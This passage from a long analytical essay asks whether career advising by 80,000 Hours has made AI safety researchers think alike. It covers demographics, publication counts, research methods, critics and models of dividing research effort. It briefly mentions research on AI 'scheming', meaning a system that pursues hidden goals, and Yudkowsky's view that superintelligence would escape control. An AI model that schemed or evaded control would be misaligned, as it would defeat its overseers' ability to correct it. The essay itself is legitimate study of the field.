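| To elite graduates who pass, then to others who pass | 20 | 8 |

With a decent test, the degree is worth about one extra person. But a test beats the elite-only filter only if an outstanding applicant is at least about four times as likely to pass it as anyone else.

The test also has to take little staff time. Each advisee takes about two and a quarter hours, so 100 calls take about 225 hours. If staff had to mark all 1,000 tests within those same hours, they could spend roughly six minutes on each. Beyond that, they would do better to skip the test and call the elite graduates. A short exercise that software can mark might meet this limit, but an essay that needs careful reading would not.

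Some evidence suggests that judging work directly can predict success. One commenter on Daniel and Todd's review cited a Canadian programme that rates inventions for a nominal fee. Many inventors go ahead despite bad ratings, so the ratings can be checked against results. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, compared with none of those with the lowest. However, inventions are easier to assess than the next 40 years of someone's career.

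A final adjustment comes from 80,000 Hours' own idea of replaceability. Elite graduates have more contacts and are more likely to enter the field without help, so advice may make less difference to them. In the example, a call to one of the other applicants is a fifth as likely to reach an outstanding person, so advice would have to make five times as much difference to the outstanding people in that group for the two calls to be worth the same. That is a large difference, but probably not impossible for someone who knows nobody in AI safety.

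### Who can afford to look promising

Credentials partly reflect wealth. The forum essay on elitism listed this among the advantages of elite selection, on the grounds that effective-altruist careers are less stable than most and people with savings can cope with this better. The essay acknowledged that even someone from a middle-class family may struggle to give several hours a week to a far-off risk while paying off $50,000 or more in student loans. This explains why poorer people drop out but is a poor reason to select against them, since grants and proper salaries can solve the same problem.

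Another commenter described the situation in Britain, citing figures from Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper. Nationally, 57% of students had part-time jobs, compared with only about 20% at Oxford, where the university advises undergraduates not to rely on earnings. A student with no family money therefore starts at a disadvantage and has less time for the reading groups and unpaid projects that make an application look good later. Work tests have the same problem. A two-hour test takes up 2,000 hours across 1,000 applicants, and those hours are harder to spare for someone with a second job or a sick parent.

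One reply to Pinsent argued that a person who got to Oxford despite being born poor is probably much cleverer than richer classmates, so selectors should take family background into account. If this is right, ignoring class makes it harder to find exceptional people, which is the purpose of the selection.

One of the 2020 interviewees said that the 80,000 Hours site was not well designed for people from poor backgrounds, and that nobody was talking to those people. When a reader later raised this on the EA Forum, Arden Koehler replied through a colleague that most of the advice was for people who had a degree or planned to get one, because 80,000 Hours thought it could help them best. She accepted that 80,000 Hours might be unintentionally alienating working-class readers.

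However, one commenter, who had first come across these ideas while delivering food by bike, had never felt excluded and discounted the passages about status and top universities. Senior people in the field had encouraged them, and the people who seemed to assume they had low potential were mostly professional community builders. The commenter thought that age, and obligations such as children or relatives with expensive illnesses, deserved more attention than class.

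The reader who had raised the matter hadn't felt excluded either. This reader had trusted the site's encouragement and applied for ambitious jobs as though the odds were the same as for an Ivy League graduate, then found out that they weren't. The graduates had more internships and contacts, and the name of their college helped when neither candidate had experience. So a welcoming tone can also do harm if the advice leaves out how much a person's starting point matters. The reader suggested an article about people who had moved between classes, but added that the practical case for class diversity did not seem especially strong.

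One commenter made the broader objection that if a movement recruits mainly from the top, the people deciding how to help the world will be those who least need help and know least about what its problems feel like. This objection is strongest for work such as poverty relief, where the people affected know things that outsiders don't. It applies less obviously to the mathematics of machine learning than to decisions about who bears the risks of AI and which risks come first. A defender of elitism in Pinsent's discussion replied that the movement should choose whatever strategy most helps the poor, animals and future beings, which assumes that the people choosing can tell what helps.

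### Readers who give up

Several of the criticisms 80,000 Hours published in 2020 were about people who never applied for anything. One interviewee knew fairly competent people, including regular donors, who thought the site was for people "vastly more impressive than they are", and some of them became sad and drifted away. Another complained that the advice seemed to recognise about ten legitimate careers, when dozens could make a huge difference. The interviewees were not a random sample of readers, so we cannot infer from their comments how common this reaction is.

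A separate EA Forum post made much the same complaint. In the replies, one reader thought the advice suited only people in the top half of their year at Oxford, and objected that the site implicitly treated someone earning $200,000 and donating $60,000 as a failure. Todd replied that the team would regard such a donor as a significant success, and that the case would rank among its 150 best results ever if the organisation had been mainly responsible and the money went to a fund it rated highly. A Cambridge mathematics graduate answered that even the top half of Oxford was too optimistic a guess, having watched friends with similar results struggle to find any job that wasn't menial.

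Discouraging people also reduces impact, which an organisation can easily overlook because acceptance figures don't include people who never apply. If the tone of a website puts off a third of the 900 ordinary applicants in the example, 6 of the 18 outstanding people among them never apply. A forum writer recalled giving a talk in early 2020, with the journalist Kelsey Piper, to a student group full of young overachievers. At the same age, the writer had been teaching English for a Japanese company on $20,000 a year, and Piper had been on leave from college, babysitting in return for room and board. Neither would have looked promising. Two cases can't establish how often this happens, but they show that a filter applied at 20 can miss capable people.

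A writer who was about to join 80,000 Hours suggested that readers stop treating its advice as a single ranking of careers. Each person has different options, and it is sensible to aim for the best of those. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow because the site publishes lists of top careers.

### Todd's two visions

Todd answered the forum complaint by saying that people had two different organisations in mind. One would give broad advice on careers with social impact, which a significant fraction of graduates could use. The other would try to fill the most serious skill shortages in the world's most pressing problems, and so would probably work with fewer people. 80,000 Hours had chosen to be the second kind.

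He gave several reasons. The problems the organisation cared about most seemed to need a small number of people in key roles. A few important career changes were easier to bring about and track than many small ones. Ordinary career advice already existed, while nobody else was doing the narrower work. The organisation had also reviewed less competitive careers, including allied health, web design and executive search, but the reviews took a long time, attracted little attention and, as far as staff knew, changed nobody's plans.

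Todd admitted that each vision made the site worse for the other's audience. Some people well placed to enter the priority careers had told him that the advice was too simplistic and they had stopped reading. He regretted that others felt demoralised, but said the overall effect was hard to know, since some readers reported that the site had made them more motivated and ambitious.

Critics replied that a public website can't confine itself to the narrower aim. Local groups routinely sent newcomers there, often before anyone knew whether they were suited to the careers it promoted. One of the 2020 interviewees said 80,000 Hours could reasonably stop addressing the public almost entirely and just match elite people with the best jobs, but could not reasonably publish for everyone and leave many readers thinking they had nothing to contribute.

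Going private would also make the narrow aim harder to achieve, because if outstanding people are rare and hard to recognise, an adviser needs a large audience to find them. Most of that audience will always be people the adviser can't place, but it can at least tell them the odds. The critic who started the forum exchange had noticed that the site's career reviews rated each path's ease of competition from 1 to 5 without explaining what the numbers meant.

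## How alike are the people and ideas in AI safety?

There doesn't seem to be a census of the people who work on AI safety. Critics who call the field homogeneous usually rely on surveys of effective altruists, which mostly cover their backgrounds, or on counts of who publishes with whom and on what topics.

### Who the people are

In the 2024 EA Survey, 68.8% of respondents were men and 26.3% were women, and the share of men has barely changed since 2018. Three-quarters of respondents were White, down from 83% in 2018, and 10% were Asian, the next largest group. The average age was 32. About 70% put themselves on the left or centre-left, 7.3% called themselves libertarians, and 4.5% put themselves on the right.

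Women make up a larger share of recent joiners than of people who joined long ago. This may be because the movement now recruits more women, in which case the imbalance should slowly shrink, or because women leave sooner than men, in which case it won't.

Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024* that 34.4% of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in the United Kingdom, 32% in the rest of Europe and 20% elsewhere. About 7% lived in low- and middle-income countries, half of them in Brazil, India, China and the Philippines. Respondents were more spread out within countries than one might expect, with under 20% living in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington and New York combined.

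Most of the 1,916 respondents who named a field of study in the 2019 survey had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Computer science was the most common subject.

AI safety could be more skewed than the movement, or less. Men in the 2024 survey were more likely than women to choose research as their main way of having an impact, while more women chose community building, communication and running organisations, so the movement's researchers are probably more male than its members as a whole. There is very little data on people in AI safety outside the movement. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, of whom 47.3% were in North America and 44.1% in Europe, leaving about eight people in the rest of the world. The team recruited mainly from the attendees of one conference, so the figures partly reflect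 who could get to it.

These groups are extremely unrepresentative of the world's population, but they look far more ordinary compared with computer science, which supplies much of AI safety's technical workforce and where women are also a minority. If advisers picked names at random from computer science departments, the field would still be mostly male. To show that advisers or employers make the imbalance worse, a critic would need to compare the field with the pool it draws on, and nobody seems to have done that.

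### Does background predict belief?

Elsey and Moss scored respondents on how much more highly they rated long-term risks, such as AI and nuclear war, than global health and mental health. People in the UK scored higher than people in the US, but only by about 0.18 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random respondent in the UK would outscore a random respondent in the US about 55% of the time. The overall ranking of causes was also fairly consistent across regions.

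A movement can recruit from more countries without getting a wider range of priorities. People probably join because they already agree with its approach. Someone in Nairobi who thinks that approach is mistaken doesn't fill in the survey, so the survey can't measure how much their background would have added.

Background sometimes affects which questions people study. One of the 17 researchers whom Bo and colleagues interviewed, a woman in a highly theoretical group, was reluctant to run studies with human participants. She feared colleagues would conclude that she was only there because she was a woman, doing "'woman' research". This is a single case, but it is the kind of link between a group's make-up and its ideas that concerns critics of homogeneity, and counting respondents by sex would not reveal it.

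### A shared culture

The best-known academic account of the field's culture is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a 2024 paper by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues in *First Monday*. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what is true. According to the abstract for a talk Ahmed gave at Princeton, the team looked for this community in four places: career advising and web forums (counted as one), AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

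The paper opens with an invented computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and decides to work on risks from AI. The student joins a company that builds language models and later realises that the same community is influencing how journalists and governments think about AI. Each step is plausible. Career advisers tell newcomers which problem matters, the forums supply vocabulary and arguments, and prizes reward work that existing members think is good.

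*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes the Ahmed study as an ethnography. According to the paper, the team found close-knit networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and saw a risk of intellectual monoculture.

This is good evidence that a shared culture exists, but much weaker evidence that the culture is unusually uniform. The team picked sites that belonged to the community, where they were bound to find common habits, and deliberately left parallel groups such as AI ethics researchers for others to study. Particle physicists also have jargon and care about reputation, and people who share a forum and a vocabulary may use both to argue with each other. This study is the most relevant of those discussed here to the criticism of advising, because it describes advising as part of how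 the community sustains itself. But it doesn't estimate how many readers of career advice changed their minds, or whether they ended up thinking more alike.

### Who works with whom

In these debates, AI ethics usually means research on harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate this field is from AI safety. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model, in that order, to select 6,442 relevant ones. They labelled each paper as pure safety, pure ethics or mixed according to the keywords it matched, and labelled each author based on their papers taken together. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

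The study's main result was that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, either safety or ethics. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. After five steps from co-author to co-author, only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% under randomly assigned labels.

The 83.1% is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that 51% of these authors were "mixed", meaning they worked in both areas. If more than four-fifths of all collaborations were between pure specialists, the mixed authors would account for less than a fifth, which seems unlikely. The calculation probably leaves out many of their collaborations. In any case, a field in which half the repeat authors have worked on both subjects is less divided than the 83.1% suggests.

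Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect safety and ethics researchers, but nearly all of this concentration comes from the shape of co-authorship networks, in which a few prolific people connect everyone. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two groups, compared with 86.4% when the labels were shuffled at random. Removing the 100 best-connected authors eliminated all paths through the top 1%, but this also happened in both randomised networks.

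Safety researchers still show a real but moderate tendency to write papers with one another, as specialists in most subjects do. It would be useful to know whether the gap is wider than the one between, say, computer vision and robotics, but the study doesn't make that comparison.

The result also depends on how AI safety is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the simplest definition, under which a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By that definition, all 2,959 of Roytburg and Miller's pure ethics papers are safety papers, and the field is twice as big and far more varied. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that this definition is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk. So the field looks uniform partly because its members and critics largely agree on calling people who work on other harms something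 else.

### What safety researchers study, and how

The most detailed count of what safety researchers publish is in *Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva, a fierce critic of the field, and Serena Oduro. The paper used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. It defined safety narrowly as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, which is roughly how the leading AI companies define it in their risk frameworks. This gave 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

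Safety papers are more concentrated by topic than ethics papers, though not by an enormous margin. Three topics make up 72% of the safety papers: interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training. The three largest topics in ethics make up 60% of the ethics papers. Based on Silva's counts, which divide each field into about 20 topics, two papers drawn at random fall under the same topic 20% of the time in safety and 14% of the time in ethics. Either of the last two figures would change if someone split up the broader topics.

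The fields differ much more in their methods. A paper can use several, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Model internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The clearest evidence that people in AI safety think alike is probably their research methods. Nearly everyone runs automated tests and almost nobody studies people, even though many of the harms in question, such as manipulation or over-reliance on AI, happen to people.

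To learn why, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people: 32 technical researchers, 26 who studied AI in its social setting, 25 in governance and 10 in philosophy and related fields. In every discipline they could compare, people wanted to do more research with human participants than they were doing. When asked how useful various methods would be against four risks, technical researchers favored human studies less than the social researchers did. But in the model Bo and colleagues fitted, technical researchers still rated human studies as the more useful approach when a risk was serious and already present, and their preference reversed only for milder and more distant risks.

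The biggest obstacles were practical. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time at 2.6, lack of funding at 2.3, and doubts about whether the methods were useful or robust at 1.2. One interviewee said a computational paper cost under $1,000. Another lost the grant for a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. Cost differences this large would push researchers toward similar experiments even if their views differed.

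Habit and prestige also matter. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the other groups did, and some thought qualitative evidence was easier to manipulate. One doctoral student said they had to "shoehorn in" the work they cared about because their adviser wanted only better benchmark scores. The adviser was an ordinary computer scientist trying to build AGI, so the pressure came from mainstream machine learning rather than effective altruism.

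The survey's respondents mostly came from a conference meant to bring safety and ethics researchers together, and those who agreed to an interview were probably already interested in human studies, so the average safety researcher may well be less sympathetic.

### The dispute over interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a trained model compute, is the usual example of a fashion in AI safety. Interpretability of all kinds is the largest topic in Silva's count, at 35% of safety papers.

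Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, collected complaints in an article on the field's insularity. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Researchers in natural language processing said that newcomers ignore the mainstream academic conferences and so keep rediscovering existing methods. In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a more innocent explanation for why academics had joined in: students need advisers, there is free pizza, and funders need people to fund.

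*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which traces how research directions in the field arose, reports that interpretability received only about $1 million in grants, while its share of scientific attention was about 37 times what that sum would predict. This counts against the part of Hendrycks's explanation that says grantmakers made interpretability fashionable, since one would expect them to have spent more on it. The total may be too low, because grants for training programmes or general support can fund interpretability research without being labelled as such. The figure also doesn't count against Anthropic's influence, because a company can make a topic popular by funding its own researchers.

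Interpretability may be popular because it's promising. A count of papers can't distinguish a correct shared judgement from a fad, but how researchers respond to disappointing results can. The evidence on this is somewhat reassuring. Transformer noted that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, and Silva found that the field had shifted over time from understanding models towards attacking and constraining them.

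Work on "scheming", in which an AI system pursues hidden goals, has drawn a similar complaint. Transformer quotes researchers who compare it with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language, when scientists who badly wanted a result read too much into what the animals did. They point out that a small, overlapping group of authors writes most of the papers on scheming, and that these authors already believed very powerful AI was near. The critics take the risk seriously but want stricter evidence for it. This seems a fairer criticism than calling a topic fashionable, because it explains how shared belief would lead to error. People who expect scheming see it in ambiguous behaviour, and the likely reviewers expect it too.

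### Critics from outside

In 2022, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru wrote a *Wired* article called *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*. Roytburg and Miller cite it for what they call the distraction argument, which is that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and public concern away from harms AI is already doing, often to people who are badly off to begin with.

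That is a claim about priorities. Its strength depends on how likely the catastrophes are, which the two sides dispute, and on whether the resources would otherwise have gone to present harms. The makeup of the field doesn't affect it. Silva's data offer a partial check on whether safety has displaced work on present harms. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed at between 5% and 7% of all accepted papers, while safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4%. Safety research has not visibly crowded ethics research out of these conferences. It may have done so in legislatures and newspapers, where this is harder to measure, and ethics research might have grown faster without AI safety.

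Silva goes further than Gebru's distraction argument. Drawing on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, *Whose Safety?* argues that Western thought treats prosperous white men as if they represented all human beings, and that AI safety has inherited this. On this view, the field reserves the word "catastrophe" for harms that would affect these men, and classes harm to Black people as "bias". As evidence, Silva reports that 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race and none name Black communities. Only 11% mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

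Some of this follows from the definitions, as Silva partly acknowledges. The classifier labeled papers about social bias as ethics unless they treated it mainly as a safety problem, so papers about race were unlikely to be labeled as safety. The 11% is low partly because catastrophic risk alone did not count as harm to people. A paper about preventing human extinction could therefore score zero, which a safety researcher would find absurd.

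The more telling finding, which doesn't depend on how the papers were sorted, is that only 3 of the 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety. The 254 include studies showing that filters meant to make models less toxic penalise speakers of African American English. It's reasonable to expect safety researchers to be interested when a safety measure harms someone, but the people studying these harms evidently saw them, or expected their readers to see them, as a matter for another field.

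These figures all cover topics, methods and vocabulary. Silva did not analyze who wrote the papers, so the figures can't show whether safety researchers are mostly white, or whether a more diverse group would choose other subjects. The paper's claims about people rely on other work, mainly an argument by Gebru and Émile Torres that the movement's ideas about intelligence descend from eugenics. But the origin of a field's ideas is poor evidence of what anyone in it now believes. For example, we can infer very little about a statistician's views from the fact that several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists.

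### Disagreement and growth

People in AI safety often disagree a great deal, even if they look uniform from outside. Roytburg and Miller trace the field to two thinkers, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagree about the danger from superintelligent AI. Bostrom thinks it could turn out very well or very badly, so research that would tip the balance is urgent. Yudkowsky thinks any superintelligence built with current methods will escape control and kill everyone. Someone who agrees with Bostrom has good reason to join a safety team at an AI company, while someone who agrees with Yudkowsky may think such teams help bring on the disaster.

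The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety (2024)*, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, were a sensible way to look for this sort of difference. The interviewer asked researchers what a catastrophe would look like, which work would reduce the risk most, whether that work could backfire, and what big mistakes the safety community had made. The interviewer also told them to answer from their own picture of the world and avoid deferring to others. Without that instruction, 50 people who reached a conclusion separately would look the same in a survey as 50 who took it from the same essay.

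Bo and colleagues found more technical disagreement. Their interviewees broadly wanted better evidence about how AI affects people but disagreed about which methods would supply it, and even about which problems deserved evaluation. Yet technical, social and governance researchers gave similar ratings for the severity of four risks, including human extinction. Much of the field may similarly agree on the dangers but not on what to do next.

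AI safety has also grown beyond the group that started it. Silva counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Saphra, who works at Harvard, told Transformer that the subject is now "super, super hot" in universities, though until recently most academics thought it very fringe. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up institutes or programmes. Investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups, and 2024 was a record year for new safety organisations.

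More employers may not bring more points of view. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours, according to Transformer. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, later became head of safety at the American government's AI standards centre. If the new institutes fill their senior posts from the old network, the range of opinions in the field won't widen, even with many more separately funded organisations. Still, a few dozen advisers and their friends probably didn't choose the thousands of people who now publish on AI safety.

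### How much of this is due to career advice?

Even if AI safety is as uniform as its harshest critics think, advising is only one of several possible causes, and Transformer's article gives examples of others. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said taking on someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. Many researchers live in London or the Bay Area, where colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. To join the AI Alignment Forum, where many of them publish, researchers need the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough to earn it. American government agencies have funded little alignment research, so nonprofits turn to donors, most of whom have ties to effective altruism.

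Any of these could make a field more uniform even without 80,000 Hours, and so could the subject itself. Hardly anyone spends a career trying to prevent a catastrophe they consider impossible, so people in AI safety will agree that one is possible however they entered the field, just as most people who work in malaria control agree that the work is worthwhile.

None of the studies above separates the effect of career advice from other influences. Ahmed and colleagues treat advising and forums as a single site. The network analysis and the paper counts don't record whether an author read a career guide. Comparing people who had an advising call with people who didn't would be misleading, because people who apply for one already share many of the organisation's views.

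To compare advised and unadvised people fairly, 80,000 Hours could take the applicants it found hard to decide on and choose by lottery which of them get calls. Researchers would ask everyone beforehand which risks worry them, which research they think is promising and why. Two or three years later, they would ask again and record what work each person had gone into. They would then measure how widely the answers varied within each group. If the advised group moved towards AI safety on average but disagreed among themselves as much as the others did, the advice would have changed people's priorities without making them think alike.

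This would need a fairly large but feasible sample. Under standard assumptions, about 160 people in each group would be enough to detect a 20% narrowing in the spread of answers, while a 10% narrowing would take about 700 in each. A group of 160 is about an eighth of a year's calls. If 80,000 Hours' automated screening system gives applicants a score, researchers could also compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it, without random assignment.

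Either design would test only the calls, because applicants who missed out would still have the website, the podcast and the job board, which reach far more people. Testing those is harder, since nobody can be kept off a public website for three years. The best available option may be to follow a large group of computer science students, starting before most of them have heard of AI safety, and see whether those who later find the field through 80,000 Hours come to agree with one another more than those who find it through a professor.

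## Does a field do worse when its members think alike?

Agreement can help a field. Astronomers agree about a great deal, mostly because they have good evidence, and they get more done as a result. Critics of effective altruism therefore need a reason to expect agreement to do harm. Carla Zoe Cremer gave the best-known one in a 2020 essay on the EA Forum, after about five years of contact with the movement.

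### The case against value alignment

Effective altruists often describe a colleague or applicant as "value-aligned". Cremer looked for a concise definition and couldn't find one. In the documents she read, the phrase could mean supporting effective altruism, sharing a worldview, or working on the problems that members of the movement thought most important. Her impression was that people counted as aligned once they had adopted enough of the movement's beliefs and habits, including its diet and jargon.

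She accepted that hiring such people is efficient, because staff who agree on the basics don't have to keep debating them, but she worried about the long run. Nobody knows how to do the most good, so the movement will make mistakes and needs people who notice them. People who share an assumption may not recognise it as one. Even if somebody does, a group that hires for agreement has few members who find the alternative plausible enough to argue for spending time on it.

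Cremer also explained how the problem could get worse. Leaders fund and hire people who think like them, while people who don't fit in leave or never join. Because the movement prizes intelligence so highly, a junior person who questions a basic belief risks seeming not to understand it. Small disagreements are safer and even win respect, so the group hears plenty of minor criticism and concludes it is good at correcting itself.

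She acknowledged that this came from her own experience and that she did not know how strongly the mechanism operated. According to survey figures she cited, 81% of effective altruists in 2019 favoured consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong, compared with 23% of philosophers. She noted that one possible explanation is that consequentialism is correct.

*Doing EA Better*, a long essay that about ten anonymous effective altruists published in January 2023, made a more specific accusation. According to the essay, people who call someone "value-aligned" usually mean that the person not only wants to do the most good but also accepts a package of conclusions, including utilitarian ethics, the overriding importance of the long-term future, and a particular way of ranking problems and thinking about existential risk. Someone could want to do the most good and reject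 nearly all of these conclusions.

The accusation implies that employers and funders turn away capable people who share the goal but not the package of views. The essay didn't count such cases and relied on what its contributors had seen. They thought the movement welcomed "shallow" criticism, which suggests technical adjustments in the movement's own language, but resisted "deep" criticism of its fundamental ideas or prominent people. One of their examples was an entry in a contest for criticisms of effective altruism that warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX later collapsed. The entry won no prize. But it is much easier to recognize a prescient entry afterwards, and a single case can't show how often good criticism loses.

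### What agreement is good for

People who defend value alignment can argue that it makes delegation easier. A grantmaker who trusts a researcher to care about preventing the same disaster can fund them without specifying every step, and the researcher can change course without arousing suspicion. Someone who privately cares about something else may follow instructions but still make the wrong choice wherever they have discretion. This is a bigger danger where results are hard to measure, as in AI safety, because the employer can't simply pay for success.

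Shared premises also save time in discussion. In an exchange on the EA Forum, an AI safety researcher said he learned much more from technical conversations than from debates about whether AI safety matters at all, since he had already heard the standard objections. He would make an exception for a critic who understood his reasons and still disagreed. This is reasonable for one researcher, but if everyone in the field does the same, nobody in it will be checking whether the premises are wrong.

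People who share goals can also disagree widely about how to achieve them. Another participant in that exchange recalled that forum readers had praised an essay by MacAskill on whether we live at the most influential time in history, while mostly rejecting its conclusion. A third had found less tolerance on LessWrong, a related site, for anyone who challenged two ideas about AI: that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that systems with different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources. This participant thought both ideas were sound. But they are predictions about machines, not values, so requiring members to accept them would be an example of what *Doing EA Better* criticized.

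Both sides could therefore be right, if selecting people for their aims helps and selecting them for their conclusions hurts. *Doing EA Better* argued that research on collective intelligence shows diverse communities are better at solving problems. Some of that research consists of mathematical models, in which one can check exactly what kind of diversity helps and why.

### Dividing up the researchers

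In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asked when a community of scientists should keep some people working on an idea that everyone considers second-best. One of his examples was continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move a continent, yet a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thought geology was better off for their persistence, even if the evidence at the time made it unreasonable.

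In his model, a fixed number of researchers choose between two methods of solving a problem. Each method's chance of success rises with every researcher who joins, towards a maximum that depends on the method. In the simplest version, the first researchers to join raise it the most. All the researchers know these chances and want the community to find the answer.

In an invented example of the same kind, either of two research agendas could solve an important problem in AI safety. With n researchers, agenda A succeeds with probability 0.5(1 - e^(-0.05n)) and agenda B with probability 0.3(1 - e^(-0.05n)). As researchers are added, A's chance of success levels off at 50% and B's at 30%, so A is more likely to succeed with any given number of researchers.

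An adviser meets 100 newcomers one at a time and recommends the agenda more likely to succeed, which is always A. With all 100 on A, the chance of success is about 0.50. If 60 had gone to A and 40 to B, A would succeed with probability 0.475 and B with probability 0.259. Assuming the two are independent, both would fail with probability 0.525 × 0.741, or about 0.39, leaving a 0.61 chance that at least one succeeds. Each recommendation is defensible on its own, but together they make the field's chance of success 11 percentage points lower than it would be with the 60/40 split.

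The adviser's mistake was to ignore where everyone else had gone. The hundredth person to join A raises the chance of success by less than 0.02 percentage points. That person would raise it by about 0.7 points, more than 40 times as much, by starting work on B. The first 17 people should all go to A, and after that some should go to B. The best split of the 100 is 58 on A and 42 on B, but 60 and 40 is almost exactly as good, so the adviser doesn't have to be precise.

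Whether dividing people helps depends on some assumptions, which the next table varies one at a time.

| Assumption | All 100 on A | 60 on A, 40 on B |
|---|---|---|
| The agendas are independent | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| At most one of them can succeed | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| B can succeed only if A does | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Independent, but each needs 100 people to reach its ceiling | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Kitcher assumed that at most one of the two methods could succeed, mainly to simplify the algebra. This makes dividing people between them look especially good, because B then works only when A fails. If B instead works only when A does, the 40 people on B add nothing, and the field would do slightly better with everyone on A. I think this is the most useful connection with Cremer's argument. People who share an assumption without noticing it may divide themselves among several agendas that all depend on it,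 and those agendas will look much more varied than they are.

The last row uses Kitcher's other version of the model, in which a method makes little progress until it has a critical mass of people. The community should divide between the two methods if each needs less than half of the workforce to reach its ceiling, but should put everyone on the better one if each needs the whole workforce. A small field with large projects may therefore be right to concentrate on one method.

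Dividing the field also helps less when the alternative is poor. If B's ceiling were 5% instead of 30%, the best plan would still put about 21 people on it, but they would add only one percentage point to the overall chance of success. Even a small drawback of splitting the field, such as needing a second set of mentors, could outweigh that gain.

Kitcher found that selfish researchers may divide themselves between agendas better than high-minded ones. Suppose each agenda in the example carries a prize, and everyone working on a successful agenda has the same chance of winning it. As more people join A, each person's chance of winning its prize shrinks, so some move to B. They stop moving when 66 people are on A and 34 on B, which gives the field a 0.61 chance of success. This can break down if B needs a critical mass of researchers, because the first person to leave A gains nothing by working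 on B alone. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory director who could move a whole group at once.

Altruists can do equally well if they take account of one another. Effective altruists usually do this when choosing problems, by favouring those that get little attention. The same approach should work for research agendas if advisers know how many people have already gone into each and update their advice as the numbers change. A published ranking that stays the same for years while thousands of people read it doesn't adjust for how many have followed it.

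### When a field gives up too soon

In Kitcher's model, everyone knows each method's chances from the start. Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, studied groups that have to learn them. His example was stomach ulcers. In 1954, a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer reported that he had found no bacteria living in the stomach in biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. He had used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly, but the study was large and careful, and most researchers abandoned the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that the theory was largely right.

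*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O’Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains Zollman's model with a story about doctors. An old drug works for 50% of patients. A new one works for 50.1%, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random opinion and gives 1,000 patients whichever drug seems better. The doctors then look at their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with, revise their opinions by the rules of probability, and repeat the process.

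Doctors already know how well the old drug works, so they learn something useful only by using the new one. If unlucky results persuade every doctor to stop using it, nobody will ever discover the mistake. Such results are common, because the new drug, though better, will cure fewer than 500 of 1,000 patients about 46% of the time. When every doctor sees every result, one unlucky run can persuade them all to stop at once. Zollman found that groups in which each doctor heard from only two colleagues took longer to agree but were more often right.

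Rosenstock and colleagues showed that this result holds only when the problem is very hard, though other researchers had taken it as a reason to value isolation. With six doctors and a new drug that works 51% of the time, limiting communication improved the success rate by only about two percentage points. At 53%, the benefit disappeared. The better drug would then look worse in only about 3% of batches, so the doctors would have few misleading results to share.

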